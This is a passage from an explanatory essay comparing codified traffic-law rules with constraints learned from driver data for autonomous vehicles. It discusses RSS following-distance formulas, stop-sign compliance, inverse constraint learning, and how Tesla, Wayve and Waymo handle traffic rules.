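On these recordings, 63.4 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule. The shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3 per cent, so fewer than one vehicle in fifty can have broken two or more. Most drivers who broke the law broke only one rule, usually the one on distance.

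The distance result is worse than it looks, because the researchers assumed a machine's reaction time and very hard braking. At equal speeds of 25 m/s, their rule requires only 9 metres, compared with 50 metres under the Highway Code's two-second gap. The required distance rises quickly when the car behind is faster (24 metres at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25), which is probably how many drivers failed. More would have failed if the rule had assumed a human reaction time. The perfect scores mean little, because nobody in the recordings needed to form an emergency lane. The speed result may also overstate compliance, since some German motorways have no posted limit.

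*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives a formula for stop signs. A car may cross the stop line only if it has stood still within a metre of the line for three seconds, where standing still means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. About 90 per cent of vehicles at two recorded German junctions complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among drivers who did must have been much lower. Some drivers who broke the rule rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it.

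The three-second stop is one of the settings the researchers can adjust. California's stop-sign law requires drivers to stop but doesn't say for how long, so an engineer who codes it has to choose a duration. A codified rule at least makes that choice visible, and a lawyer who thinks three seconds is too long can ask for a different number.

### Mobileye's rules and the minimum gap

In 2017, Mobileye published a rule set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It starts from five principles: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define each principle mathematically. They accept that no car can rule out being hit, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway, so they aim for a car that never causes a crash.

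For the first principle they calculate the smallest gap that is safe if the car in front brakes hard and the car behind takes a moment to react, possibly while still accelerating:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The table shows the minimum gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a = 2, b = 6 and c = 8 m/s².

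| | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 12.75 m | 39.75 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 56.33 m | 65.33 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 39.06 m | 39.06 m |
| Minimum gap | 30.0 m | 66.0 m |

One more second of reaction time adds 36 metres to the following distance. The rear car covers 25 of those metres at its original speed, and the other 11 come from assuming that it may speed up before it brakes.

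At 25 m/s, 30 metres is a headway of 1.2 seconds, a little shorter than the 1.42-second highway average that Huang and colleagues found. A car that reacts in half a second could follow this rule and still drive about as close as people do. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to leave a 2.6-second gap, more than the Highway Code recommends on a dry road.

RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too short. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front. It starts from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a KeYmaera X proof of the same result for motion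 along the road. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with computer decisions. The guarantee also holds for the Python code generated from the verified model.

The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than c. Mobileye could remove that risk by assuming the front car might stop instantly, but with a half-second reaction time, the minimum gap would then rise from 30 to 69 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow. They also reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, since in most societies such a car would be overcautious and block traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS for driver assistance, repeats the aim of allowing agile driving.

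So the values of a, b, c and ρ in RSS express a judgement about how much risk to accept. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Mobileye wants regulators to help set the values, although a developer could also fit them to recorded driving, which would make the design a hybrid.

Mobileye presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not come from any national law. RSS is public and checkable, but a company wrote it. Unless a legislature or regulator adopts it, it lacks the democratic authority that makes codified rules attractive to many of their supporters.

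### Getting requirements from legal text automatically

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and language models might do some of it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for deriving driving requirements directly from Chinese traffic law. The team, led from Tongji University in Shanghai, split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-junction, and had a language model decide which tags apply to each provision.

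The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. When they asked it about each tag, it found nearly all the right ones but added many wrong ones, often matching a provision that mentioned traffic lights to "crosswalk" because the two usually occur together. They then trained a short string of numbers for each tag and fed it to the model along with the question. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.804. The best alternative, which looked up passages in an official description of traffic scenarios, scored 0.513.

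Recall was 0.953, so the system missed about one correct tag in twenty. Precision was 0.763, so roughly one in four of the tags it attached was wrong. These extra tags, the more common error, could be dangerous because they would tend to make a car overlook laws that bind it. The system retrieves a provision only when all of its tags are present in the scene. If it wrongly tags a rule about traffic lights with "crosswalk", a car that relied on the tags would not find that rule at a light without a crosswalk. A missing tag makes the system apply the rule too widely.

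The second half of the study used OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios. Jian and colleagues cut these into 104,608 segments with 896 distinct combinations of tags. For each combination, the system wrote out what a car must do and must not do, and they compared its output with requirements that people had derived. The system scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice as high as the best alternatives (0.364 and 0.390). These scores measure how many words the two versions share, so they do not measure what share of the legal requirements was right. They are too low for a car to use the output without human review, though a lawyer might well prefer correcting such a draft to starting from scratch.

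Jian and colleagues also installed a compliance monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition. The cars drove on real roads with virtual traffic, through 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85 per cent crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The researchers blame the wider problem of violations on training from driving data without an equivalent of the theory test that human drivers take. But they do not compare learned with rule-based cars among the competitors, so their results don't show which design breaks the law less.

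### Vague terms

Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, tested the usual objections to codified rules against Dutch traffic law in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). He found the law more precise than critics might expect, because drivers need clear rules to coordinate with one another. Only three articles are really open-ended. The most important for driving is Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids behavior that causes or may cause danger or impedes traffic. The more detailed regulations also contain some vague terms. For example, drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

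Prakken answers that a car needs only a policy that complies with a legal term, not the term's full meaning, and that government and industry could agree on such a policy. The Munich junction rules show how this works for a yellow light. A car must stop if it can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h that takes about 24 metres, so a car further away must stop and a closer one may continue. A court might draw the line elsewhere in a particular case, but the car has a definite rule that most people would call reasonable.

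This is harder for Article 5 and for the law on compensation after a crash. Dutch courts expect motorists to anticipate other people's mistakes, including cyclists without lights and children who run into the road. Prakken found the courts' decisions too few and too inconsistent to yield clear rules, whether a program reasons from past cases or learns from them statistically. Even the easier rules can be difficult for sensors. Dutch drivers must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, so the car has to recognise both.

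### Conflicting rules and unwritten exceptions

Traffic rules often conflict, but the law usually specifies which one prevails. In the Netherlands, signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs on giving way. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. Instructions from a police officer override both signs and rules, so a driver must stop in a junction if an officer orders it, despite the ban on blocking junctions. Prakken also found a conflict over priority that the statutes did not resolve and the Dutch Supreme Court later settled.

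Programmers can store the priorities between traffic rules separately or build them into each rule as exceptions. With exceptions built in, the duty to keep right becomes "keep to the rightmost lane unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs you elsewhere". Prakken considers the problem of representing such exceptions essentially solved. Where the law does not rank the rules, developers can set the order themselves in a rulebook, which usually leads to a hybrid of codified and learned constraints.

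Unwritten exceptions are a bigger problem for codified rules. Prakken gives two examples of illegal driving that people accept: slightly exceeding the speed limit in a line of cars doing the same, and crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken concludes that a car should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one influence alongside social conventions and common sense. This conclusion lends considerable support to the case for learning from drivers.

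Chinese motorway law shows how a literal reading can go wrong. Article 80 requires a gap of at least 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres at lower speeds, and Article 78 sets a minimum speed of 60 km/h. Yu and colleagues coded both articles into a monitor and tested it on recordings that included traffic jams. It reported high rates of speed and distance violations. Drivers in a jam can't reach 60 km/h, and if they left a 50-metre gap, other cars would soon fill it. Human readers understand that the articles are meant for moving traffic, but the coded rules also apply to jams unless a programmer adds an exception.

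One reply from supporters of codified rules is that the law already contains broad exceptions. In Dutch traffic law, Article 5 overrides the detailed rules when following them would cause danger, and a general principle of Dutch criminal law can excuse a driver who safely passes a red light to get an injured person to hospital. But as Prakken points out, a logic program cannot detect when an exception is needed unless someone has described that exception in specific terms.

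The other reply is to separate breaking a rule from being punished for it. In the simulation by Sartor and colleagues, one program records possible violations and another later decides whether each was punishable or fell under an exception. This keeps the written rule intact and leaves a record of every departure from it. The record is more useful to a court than to the car, which still has to decide on the spot whether to break the rule.

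### The cost of upkeep

The amount of traffic law to codify is modest, although Jian and colleagues criticise hand-written rule bases as laborious to build, expensive to maintain when laws change and hard to extend to complex situations. Yu and colleagues found that only 25 articles of China's main traffic regulation concern how a motor vehicle is driven, and they divided these into just over 90 clauses. Prakken writes that Dutch traffic law is smaller and changes less often than tax or social security law, for which programmers have already built working systems.

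Expanding to other countries multiplies the work, but not all of it has to be repeated. According to Yu and colleagues, traffic laws around the world mostly restrict the same kinds of behavior but set different thresholds. The Munich researchers wrote predicates such as "in front of" so that others could reuse them for other countries' laws. However, their junction rules do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, buses or signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view. Counting clauses therefore understates the work, because much of it lies in the situations that each clause has to cover.

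### Effects on traffic

Codified rules can keep an autonomous vehicle from obstructing traffic, because they can forbid driving too slowly. Prakken recounts how police in California stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph for safety. California law forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, so a car that followed all of the law would have gone faster. The Munich motorway rules include the same duty.

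A more serious worry is that if an automated car leaves a safe gap on a busy road, other drivers may move into it, so the car drops back and more drivers move in. Althoff and Lösch (2016), in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested this on American recordings from June 2005, covering 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101. They treated each car as if it were automated, keeping its recorded position and speed but reducing its reaction time from 2 seconds to 0.3. They then counted how many gaps were too short to be safe, excluding gaps more than five times the safe distance.

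| Share of gaps that were unsafe | Human (2 s) | Automated (0.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lankershim Boulevard, following | 51.63% | 3.26% |
| US 101, following | 61.02% | 1.09% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, just after a cut-in | 48.29% | 10.62% |
| US 101, just after a cut-in | 78.60% | 14.12% |

On these figures, an automated car could nearly always drive as close as people do and still keep a safe distance. Cut-ins remain a problem, but some drivers cut into gaps that were already too short, so following more closely would not have kept them out. The results were similar for reaction times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

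The result depends heavily on how hard each car can brake. Althoff and Lösch assume both cars brake at 8 m/s², so at equal speeds the safe gap is only the distance covered during the reaction time. At 25 m/s with a 0.3-second reaction time, that is 7.5 metres. The gap rises to 23 metres with the RSS values used above, in which the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, and many more of the recorded gaps would then have been unsafe. The test also assumes that the sensors detect every surrounding vehicle without further delay.

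Following distance is also the rule that gives a machine the best chance of satisfying both the law and other drivers. The law requires a gap long enough to stop in, and a car that reacts faster needs a shorter one. Speed limits and stop signs apply equally to every car, whatever its reaction time. A car that keeps to 55 mph on a highway where most drivers do 64 will have traffic constantly overtaking it, however quickly it reacts.

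## The case for learning constraints from drivers

Supporters of learning from drivers argue that a car whose habits differ from those of human drivers is harder to share a road with, even when it obeys the law. People on the road predict one another largely from habit. If a car drives legally but more slowly than the traffic around it, the drivers behind it have to notice how slow it is and find a way past.

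Supporters of learning from drivers also argue that much of what good drivers know is missing from the statutes. When a car meets a bus on a narrow road, one of them has to wait, and the drivers usually work out which one without any sign. Auto Express gives this as an example of what Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, wants its system to learn from watching people.

Other limits depend too much on circumstances to be captured by a single number. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) gives the example of a planner that must keep a set distance from any parked vehicle it passes. The rule works on most roads, but on a narrow one it can leave the planner with no trajectory. Most human drivers would slow down and pass with less room. An engineer would have to foresee each such exception, whereas drivers deal with them every day and leave a record of how they did it.

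### Choosing a gap in traffic

Traffic law can leave much to the driver's judgment, as it does in left turns across oncoming traffic. Where there is no green arrow, the rules usually require drivers to yield and allow them to go when it is safe. An engineer can't tell from these rules whether a two-second gap is enough or whether a car that waits ten seconds is too cautious. In Phoenix and San Francisco, people complained that automated cars took too long over these turns, or started to turn and then braked hard.

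Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, got the missing numbers by observing traffic. Their study for Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, used a public camera above a junction in Jackson, Wyoming. They trained a neural network to locate each vehicle and recorded whether each waiting driver took or refused the available gap. They collected more than 5,000 decisions this way, about 2,000 of them on snowy days, and another 22,000 from a camera at a roundabout.

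At the junction, the distance to the oncoming vehicle alone predicted 89.8 per cent of the decisions. The time until it arrived predicted only 83.3 per cent, although earlier research had treated time as the main factor. At roundabouts, distance and time predicted decisions equally well. Peng and colleagues suggest that drivers can judge the speed of a car crossing their field of view, but not of one coming straight at them.

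If drivers go by distance because they judge speed poorly, the data partly record a limit of human eyesight. An oncoming car 60 metres away arrives in four seconds at 15 m/s and in three at 20 m/s, but a driver who goes by distance treats the two cases alike. An automated car can measure the speed, so there is no reason for it to copy this. Snow made no noticeable difference to the gaps drivers accepted, though the Highway Code's guidance is to leave much more room on slippery roads. Oncoming traffic may have been slower in the snow, which would have made the same distance safer.

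Driver data are a more convincing guide to when a car is too cautious. If nearly every driver accepts a gap of a certain size in traffic, a car that waits for a larger one will surprise the driver behind. Companies testing automated vehicles in California reported 105 crashes in 2019, and in most of them a human driver hit the automated car from behind or from the side. Peng and colleagues infer that some of the cars were too cautious and strayed too far from driving norms. That is plausible, but the crash reports alone don't establish it.

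### Copying recorded actions

Imitation learning, the most direct way to use such recordings, needs pairs of situations and actions: what was around the car, and what the driver did next. A network receives the situation and predicts the action. Training then adjusts the network to reduce an error such as

error = average of (predicted action − recorded action)²

Nothing in this formula refers to a rule, so the network has only the drivers' example to go by.

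Training a network to minimise this kind of error also pushes its predictions towards averages. Suppose four drivers in five roll past a stop sign at 10 km/h and the fifth stops. If the network has to predict a single speed, its error is lowest at 8 km/h, which none of them drove. Newer networks avoid this by predicting several trajectories and a probability for each. But a network that reproduced these drivers accurately would still roll past the sign 80 per cent of the time.

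Small mistakes can also grow. A car that drifts slightly out of position is in a situation that few recorded drivers faced, so its next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers reduce the problem by adding recordings of recoveries or by training the system in simulation.

Even a model that imitates drivers perfectly has no separate list of what it must not do. It avoids both a lake and a bumpy patch of tarmac because drivers avoided them. Constraint inference tries to distinguish what drivers avoid because it is forbidden from what they merely prefer to avoid.

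### Inferring what drivers treat as forbidden

If drivers could have saved time by doing something and none of them ever did it, they may have regarded it as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the goal is known, for example to arrive quickly, and that people pursue it imperfectly, so that cheaper trajectories are more common but costlier ones also occur:

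probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(−cost)

A constraint rules out some trajectories and redistributes their probability among the rest. The most likely constraint is the one that rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability without excluding any that a demonstrator followed.

Without limits, this method would forbid everything absent from the recordings. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each covering one place, one action or one feature of the surroundings. They repeatedly add whichever constraint explains the most and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. From the paths alone, it detected the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

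A hypothetical stop sign at an empty junction shows what the method would learn from drivers. Drivers there lose only time, which is three seconds for a full stop, one for a rolling stop and none for driving straight through. Of 100 recorded drivers, 80 make a rolling stop and 20 stop fully.

| Behavior | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability with no constraint | Probability if driving through is forbidden | Recorded drivers |
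|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0 s | 1.000 | 70.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Roll | 1 s | 0.368 | 25.9% | 88.1% | 80 |
| Full stop | 3 s | 0.050 | 3.5% | 11.9% | 20 |

With no constraint, about 70 of the 100 drivers should have gone straight through, but none did. Forbidding drivers from going straight through makes every recorded action 3.4 times as probable, which raises the log-probability of each demonstration by ln(1.418 ÷ 0.418), or about 1.22.

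The statute's rule, "stop fully", also forbids rolling. Under this rule, each of the 80 rolls has zero probability, so the whole set of observations does too, and the method rejects the rule. A single roll among the 100 drivers would have been enough to reject it. The method therefore learns the custom at this junction instead of the law.

A car that uses the learned constraint may comply with the law even less than the drivers did. The drivers stopped 20 per cent of the time, and a car that imitated them would do the same. But a planner that minimises travel time, and whose only constraint is not to drive straight through, will make a rolling stop every time.

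### Tests on highway traffic

The volunteers' room had a few dozen squares, while a road has continuous positions and speeds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's method and gave its name to a family of techniques that alternate between two steps. The computer trains a driver to do as well as it can under the current constraint, then revises the constraint to penalise whatever this driver does that the demonstrators did not.

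In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested four such methods in traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the demonstrations came from trained computer agents. The researchers gave the agents a rule, either to stay at or below 40 m/s (89 mph) or to keep at least 20 metres from other cars, and checked whether the methods could recover it. They could not have checked this with human demonstrators, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow.

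The methods recovered the constraints only roughly. Cars trained on the inferred constraint broke the speed rule in 14 to 33 per cent of runs and the distance rule in 19 to 41 per cent, depending on the method. Cars trained with the method that led to the fewest violations drove much worse than the others. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and better driving on the same two tests. Even so, these are simple rules with one number each, and the demonstrators were following them on purpose.

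Rezaee and Yadmellat, who work at Huawei, learned constraints from recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101. Their planner generates 91 candidate trajectories by combining seven positions across the road with 13 speeds between 0 and 24 m/s. It begins with no constraints and picks the candidate with the smoothest ride and a speed close to the limit. A network trained on the recordings estimates how closely that choice resembles human driving. If the resemblance is too weak, the choice becomes an example of what to forbid, and the recorded driver's actions become examples of what to allow. A classifier learns to distinguish the two, the planner chooses again under the new constraint, and the process repeats.

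In tests, 0.5 per cent of the resulting plans ended in a collision and 0.3 per cent left the road. In another 1.6 per cent of cases, the constraint ruled out all 91 candidates. The planner had no hand-written rule against hitting other cars, so it had learned to avoid them mostly from the recordings. But one collision in 200 plans is far too many for a planner that a car depends on. The researchers also tested only single plans instead of continuous driving, because the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths whatever the car did.

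Rezaee and Yadmellat propose adding the learned constraint to existing planners. Engineers can still adjust comfort or speed by hand without retraining anything, which they could not easily do with a network that imitates all of driving.

High scores in this field need careful reading. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings to learn how common each small change in a vehicle's motion is, then built a planner that avoids the uncommon ones. They report that it violated the learned constraint 0 per cent of the time. Because the planner enforces that same constraint, the result shows that the enforcement works but is little evidence that the constraint is right. They also set some limits by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h).

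### What Tesla and Wayve teach their cars

Two companies, including Tesla, have built products around learning from drivers. Tesla explains its position most fully in *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Tesla says the network at the core of the system learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and that respect for traffic rules emerges from that learning. It calls the approach "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for exemptions from the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems.

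Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues more broadly in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that a car that learns from recordings of people also picks up their values. Cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to go through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The puddle example supports learning from drivers, since few people would want to write a statute about it. But how people drive may not reflect their values, as when drivers speed past a school even though they think it's wrong.

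One of the exemptions would replace a written limit with one based on how people drive. Tesla wants the system to be able to exceed the speed limit it has detected when the surrounding traffic does. To support this, Tesla examined 680 moments in Europe when the car was over the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. In all but 12, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Tesla adds that the detected limit is sometimes wrong, and that following the traffic then corrects the error. However, a car doing 45 mph in a 30 mph zone would also pass this test if everyone else did 45.

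In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, asked the EU to reject two speed functions of Tesla's FSD system. In November, the Dutch vehicle authority approved a change that Tesla had requested. The system may now exceed speed limits in Europe by at most 10 per cent, Afonso reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to the council's *Q&A* (2026).

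Tesla's own tests suggest that learned driving is better at yielding at bike lanes than at obeying stop signs and bus lanes. On fixed routes in six European cities, a safety driver took over whenever the car was about to do something unsafe or illegal. The car failed 10 of 7,108 tests of yielding at bike lanes, or 0.14 per cent. It failed about 7 per cent of tests at stop signs (191 of 2,707) and at bus lanes (95 of 1,329), the worst results among 24 kinds of test. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical. Drivers can often roll past a stop sign or stray into an empty bus lane without danger, so a system that learned mainly from what drivers avoid might well be weakest on such rules. Misread signs could also produce this pattern.

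Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told the Associated Press that the company uses no hand-coded rules and trains its AI on millions of hours of data gathered by its cars (Fortune, 2026). On a demonstration ride in London, the car held 19 mph on an open stretch, just under the limit. Learning from drivers therefore need not produce a car that speeds, although a demonstration with a reporter on board is weak evidence of how the car usually drives.

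Some of what Wayve's system does would be hard to write as a rule. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes the system edging forward cautiously at turns where the view is blocked, a behavior that emerged from training.

Learning may also reduce the work of moving to a new country. After training in Britain, Wayve gave its system 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a fivefold improvement after the first 100 hours and a 40-fold improvement after the other 400. Autonomous Vehicle International lists right turns on red among the skills the system learned. More than half of the American drivers counted at such turns did not stop first, so what the system learned about them depends on who was driving. The results for Wayve's system come from the company itself, but they support learning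 as an alternative to codifying each country's traffic law by hand.

### Bad habits

The obvious objection is that a car that learns from drivers will learn their faults, which are common in ordinary driving data. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports two faults that are also common among people, but a road test can't establish whether the car copied them or made its own mistakes.

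Developers can filter the recordings. In the stop-sign example, if they delete the 80 rolling stops and keep the 20 full stops, the method accepts "stop fully", with a gain of 3.35 per demonstration. But the developers used the statute to decide what to delete, so the constraint now comes indirectly from the written law.

Filtering also discards useful demonstrations. In a simulated test, *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) uses demonstrations in which a car meets a pedestrian and does not always keep a safe distance. The paper argues for keeping the failures because they show how an expert reacts in an emergency. The researchers trained on all the demonstrations and imposed limits on distance and acceleration, which were again written by people. The learned driver broke both limits less than the expert had.

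Another remedy is to choose better drivers. Tesla's trained operators have driven about two million miles in Europe to produce what the company calls "Golden Manual" data. At an average of 30 mph, that is about seven and a half years of driving, while Elluswamy says that customers' cars supply 500 years' worth every day. A company that relied only on selected drivers would have far fewer examples of unusual events. It would also have to decide what makes a driver good, and if that includes obeying the law, it would again be relying partly on codified rules.

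A third possibility is to let the method tolerate some violations. In Connecticut, about 24 per cent of drivers stopped, 71 per cent rolled and 5 per cent went straight through. With those drivers in the stop-sign example, the original version would reject even the ban on driving through, and learn nothing. If the method instead allows for one driver in 20 ignoring the constraint, it accepts the ban, which gains about 0.98 per demonstration, but "stop fully" still does worse than no constraint.

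Tolerance thus helps the learner ignore a reckless minority, but it can't recover a law that most drivers break. Experiments with simulated robots support this. As Liu and colleagues raised the share of demonstrations containing violations from 20 to 50 and then 80 per cent, the learned behavior broke the true constraint more often. Even the most robust method did much worse at 80 per cent, the share of rolls in the example.

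Supporters can reply that if four in five careful drivers ignore a rule at an empty junction, it may be a bad rule for empty junctions. That is a claim about safety, and the share of drivers who ignore the rule does not settle it.

### Rare situations

Drivers can only demonstrate rules they have occasion to follow. None of the drivers in the German motorway recordings had to form an emergency lane, and few people ever meet a military column. Suppose an ordinary driver meets some situation once in 5,000 hours, or about every 14 years at an hour of driving a day. The largest public dataset described earlier, with 1,667 hours, has only a 28 per cent chance of containing it.

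Large fleets are the best answer to the rarity of some driving situations. Five hundred years of driving a day is about 4.4 million hours, so a situation that arises about once every 5,000 hours would occur nearly 900 times a day. Tesla's software selects the most valuable examples for training, so rare events need not be lost in the hours of ordinary traffic.

More driving data does not help a system learn a rule against something nobody wants to do. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the method failed to discover that a diagonal move was forbidden, because the move led away from the goal and so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. More data also does not help on the first morning a new law applies, such as the Welsh speed limit, although a large fleet could learn within days or weeks how drivers had responded.

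### Preference or prohibition

The same recordings often fit more than one explanation. Suppose that the drivers at the empty stop sign had no rule against driving through, but disliked the risk as much as losing five seconds. Driving through would then be the option they disliked most of the three, and fewer than two drivers in 100 should choose it, so it would not be surprising to see none. Adding the ban would improve the fit by only 0.016 per demonstration, compared with 1.22 before. The method's answer therefore depends heavily on how much the engineer assumed drivers dislike each option.

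A car that has learned a prohibition will never drive through, however late its passenger is, but one that has learned a preference against it will do so once the time saved outweighs the risk.

One way to address this kind of ambiguity about what a person is pursuing is to watch the same people in different conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can resolve it. A driving simulator can change the road conditions easily, though each new demonstration still takes a skilled driver's time. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend constraint inference to cases where the driver can't be sure of the outcome, and estimate the driver's risk tolerance along with the constraint.

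A further ambiguity remains even if every driver is perfectly safe. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who drives through a forest without hitting a tree. It proves that the method learns a region larger than the trees themselves, which includes every position and speed from which this car could no longer avoid one. A safe driver never enters any of this region, so the recordings can't separate a tree from the space in front of it.

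The size of that space depends on the vehicle. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and a heavier one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40. A constraint learned from the lighter car would let the heavier one get within 30 metres of an obstacle at that speed, which is too close for it to stop. Developers who sell one system for many kinds of vehicle would have to correct for this. A codified rule such as "do not hit anything" applies to both vehicles unchanged, and each can calculate its own braking distance.

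### Reading a learned constraint

A lawyer can read the formula for a safe distance and object to a number in it, but nobody can do that with millions of network parameters. Developers can at least test how a network behaves, as Tesla does with a simulator that generates realistic scenes. Rezaee and Yadmellat can also draw their learned constraint as a map of where the car may go at a given moment.

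Some researchers instead turn the learned constraints into written rules. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) trained a network that can be translated into a logical rule, such as "forbidden if x is below 10 and y is above 4". They tested it on a simple task in which an agent crosses a partly closed area. The learned region and the true one overlapped by 86 per cent (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). *ILCL* (2025) takes a similar approach to constraints that unfold over time, like those the Munich researchers wrote by hand in temporal logic.

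If these methods eventually work on real traffic, developers could print the rules a car had learned from drivers and compare them with the statute. At the hypothetical stop sign, the rule would be "do not drive straight through", and someone would then have to decide whether to keep it.

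## The case for combining written rules with driving data

Written rules and recorded driving tend to have different weaknesses. The Highway Code is vague about wet roads, but researchers can measure the gaps drivers leave in the rain. Researchers can't infer a stop-sign law from recordings if most drivers break it, but the statute sets it out in a sentence. Supporters of combining them want to use each source where the other is weak. The hard cases are those in which the two sources conflict.

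Developers combine the two in four main ways:

- A network learns to drive, and separate software checks its plans against written rules.
- People write the rules, and driving data supply the numbers in them.
- People write the rules, and human judgements help to rank them.
- A network trains on a reward that counts both obeying the rules and resembling an expert driver.

### Learned driving with a separate check

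In Waymo's cars, a network proposes how to drive and a second system approves each proposal. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the learned part. One component combines camera, laser and radar readings for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn round even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

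Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard validation layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo uses this layer because even the best models, with trillions of parameters, "still hallucinate".

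A layer like this could reject any rolling stops the network had learned from human drivers. However, Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among its techniques, so it is more than a set of formulas like the Munich motorway rules, and a lawyer couldn't check it line by line. Waymo doesn't list the laws the layer enforces in either account, or explain what the car does when every proposed trajectory breaks one.

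Waymo also uses written law in training. Its AI evaluator, the Critic, looks for faults ranging from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. When the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, Waymo generates better versions of the same manoeuvre, trains the network on them and tests the result in simulation. The company once relied heavily on recordings of good human drivers, but it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones. This probably means that human drivers supply a shrinking share of what the network learns and that the standards built into the Critic matter more.

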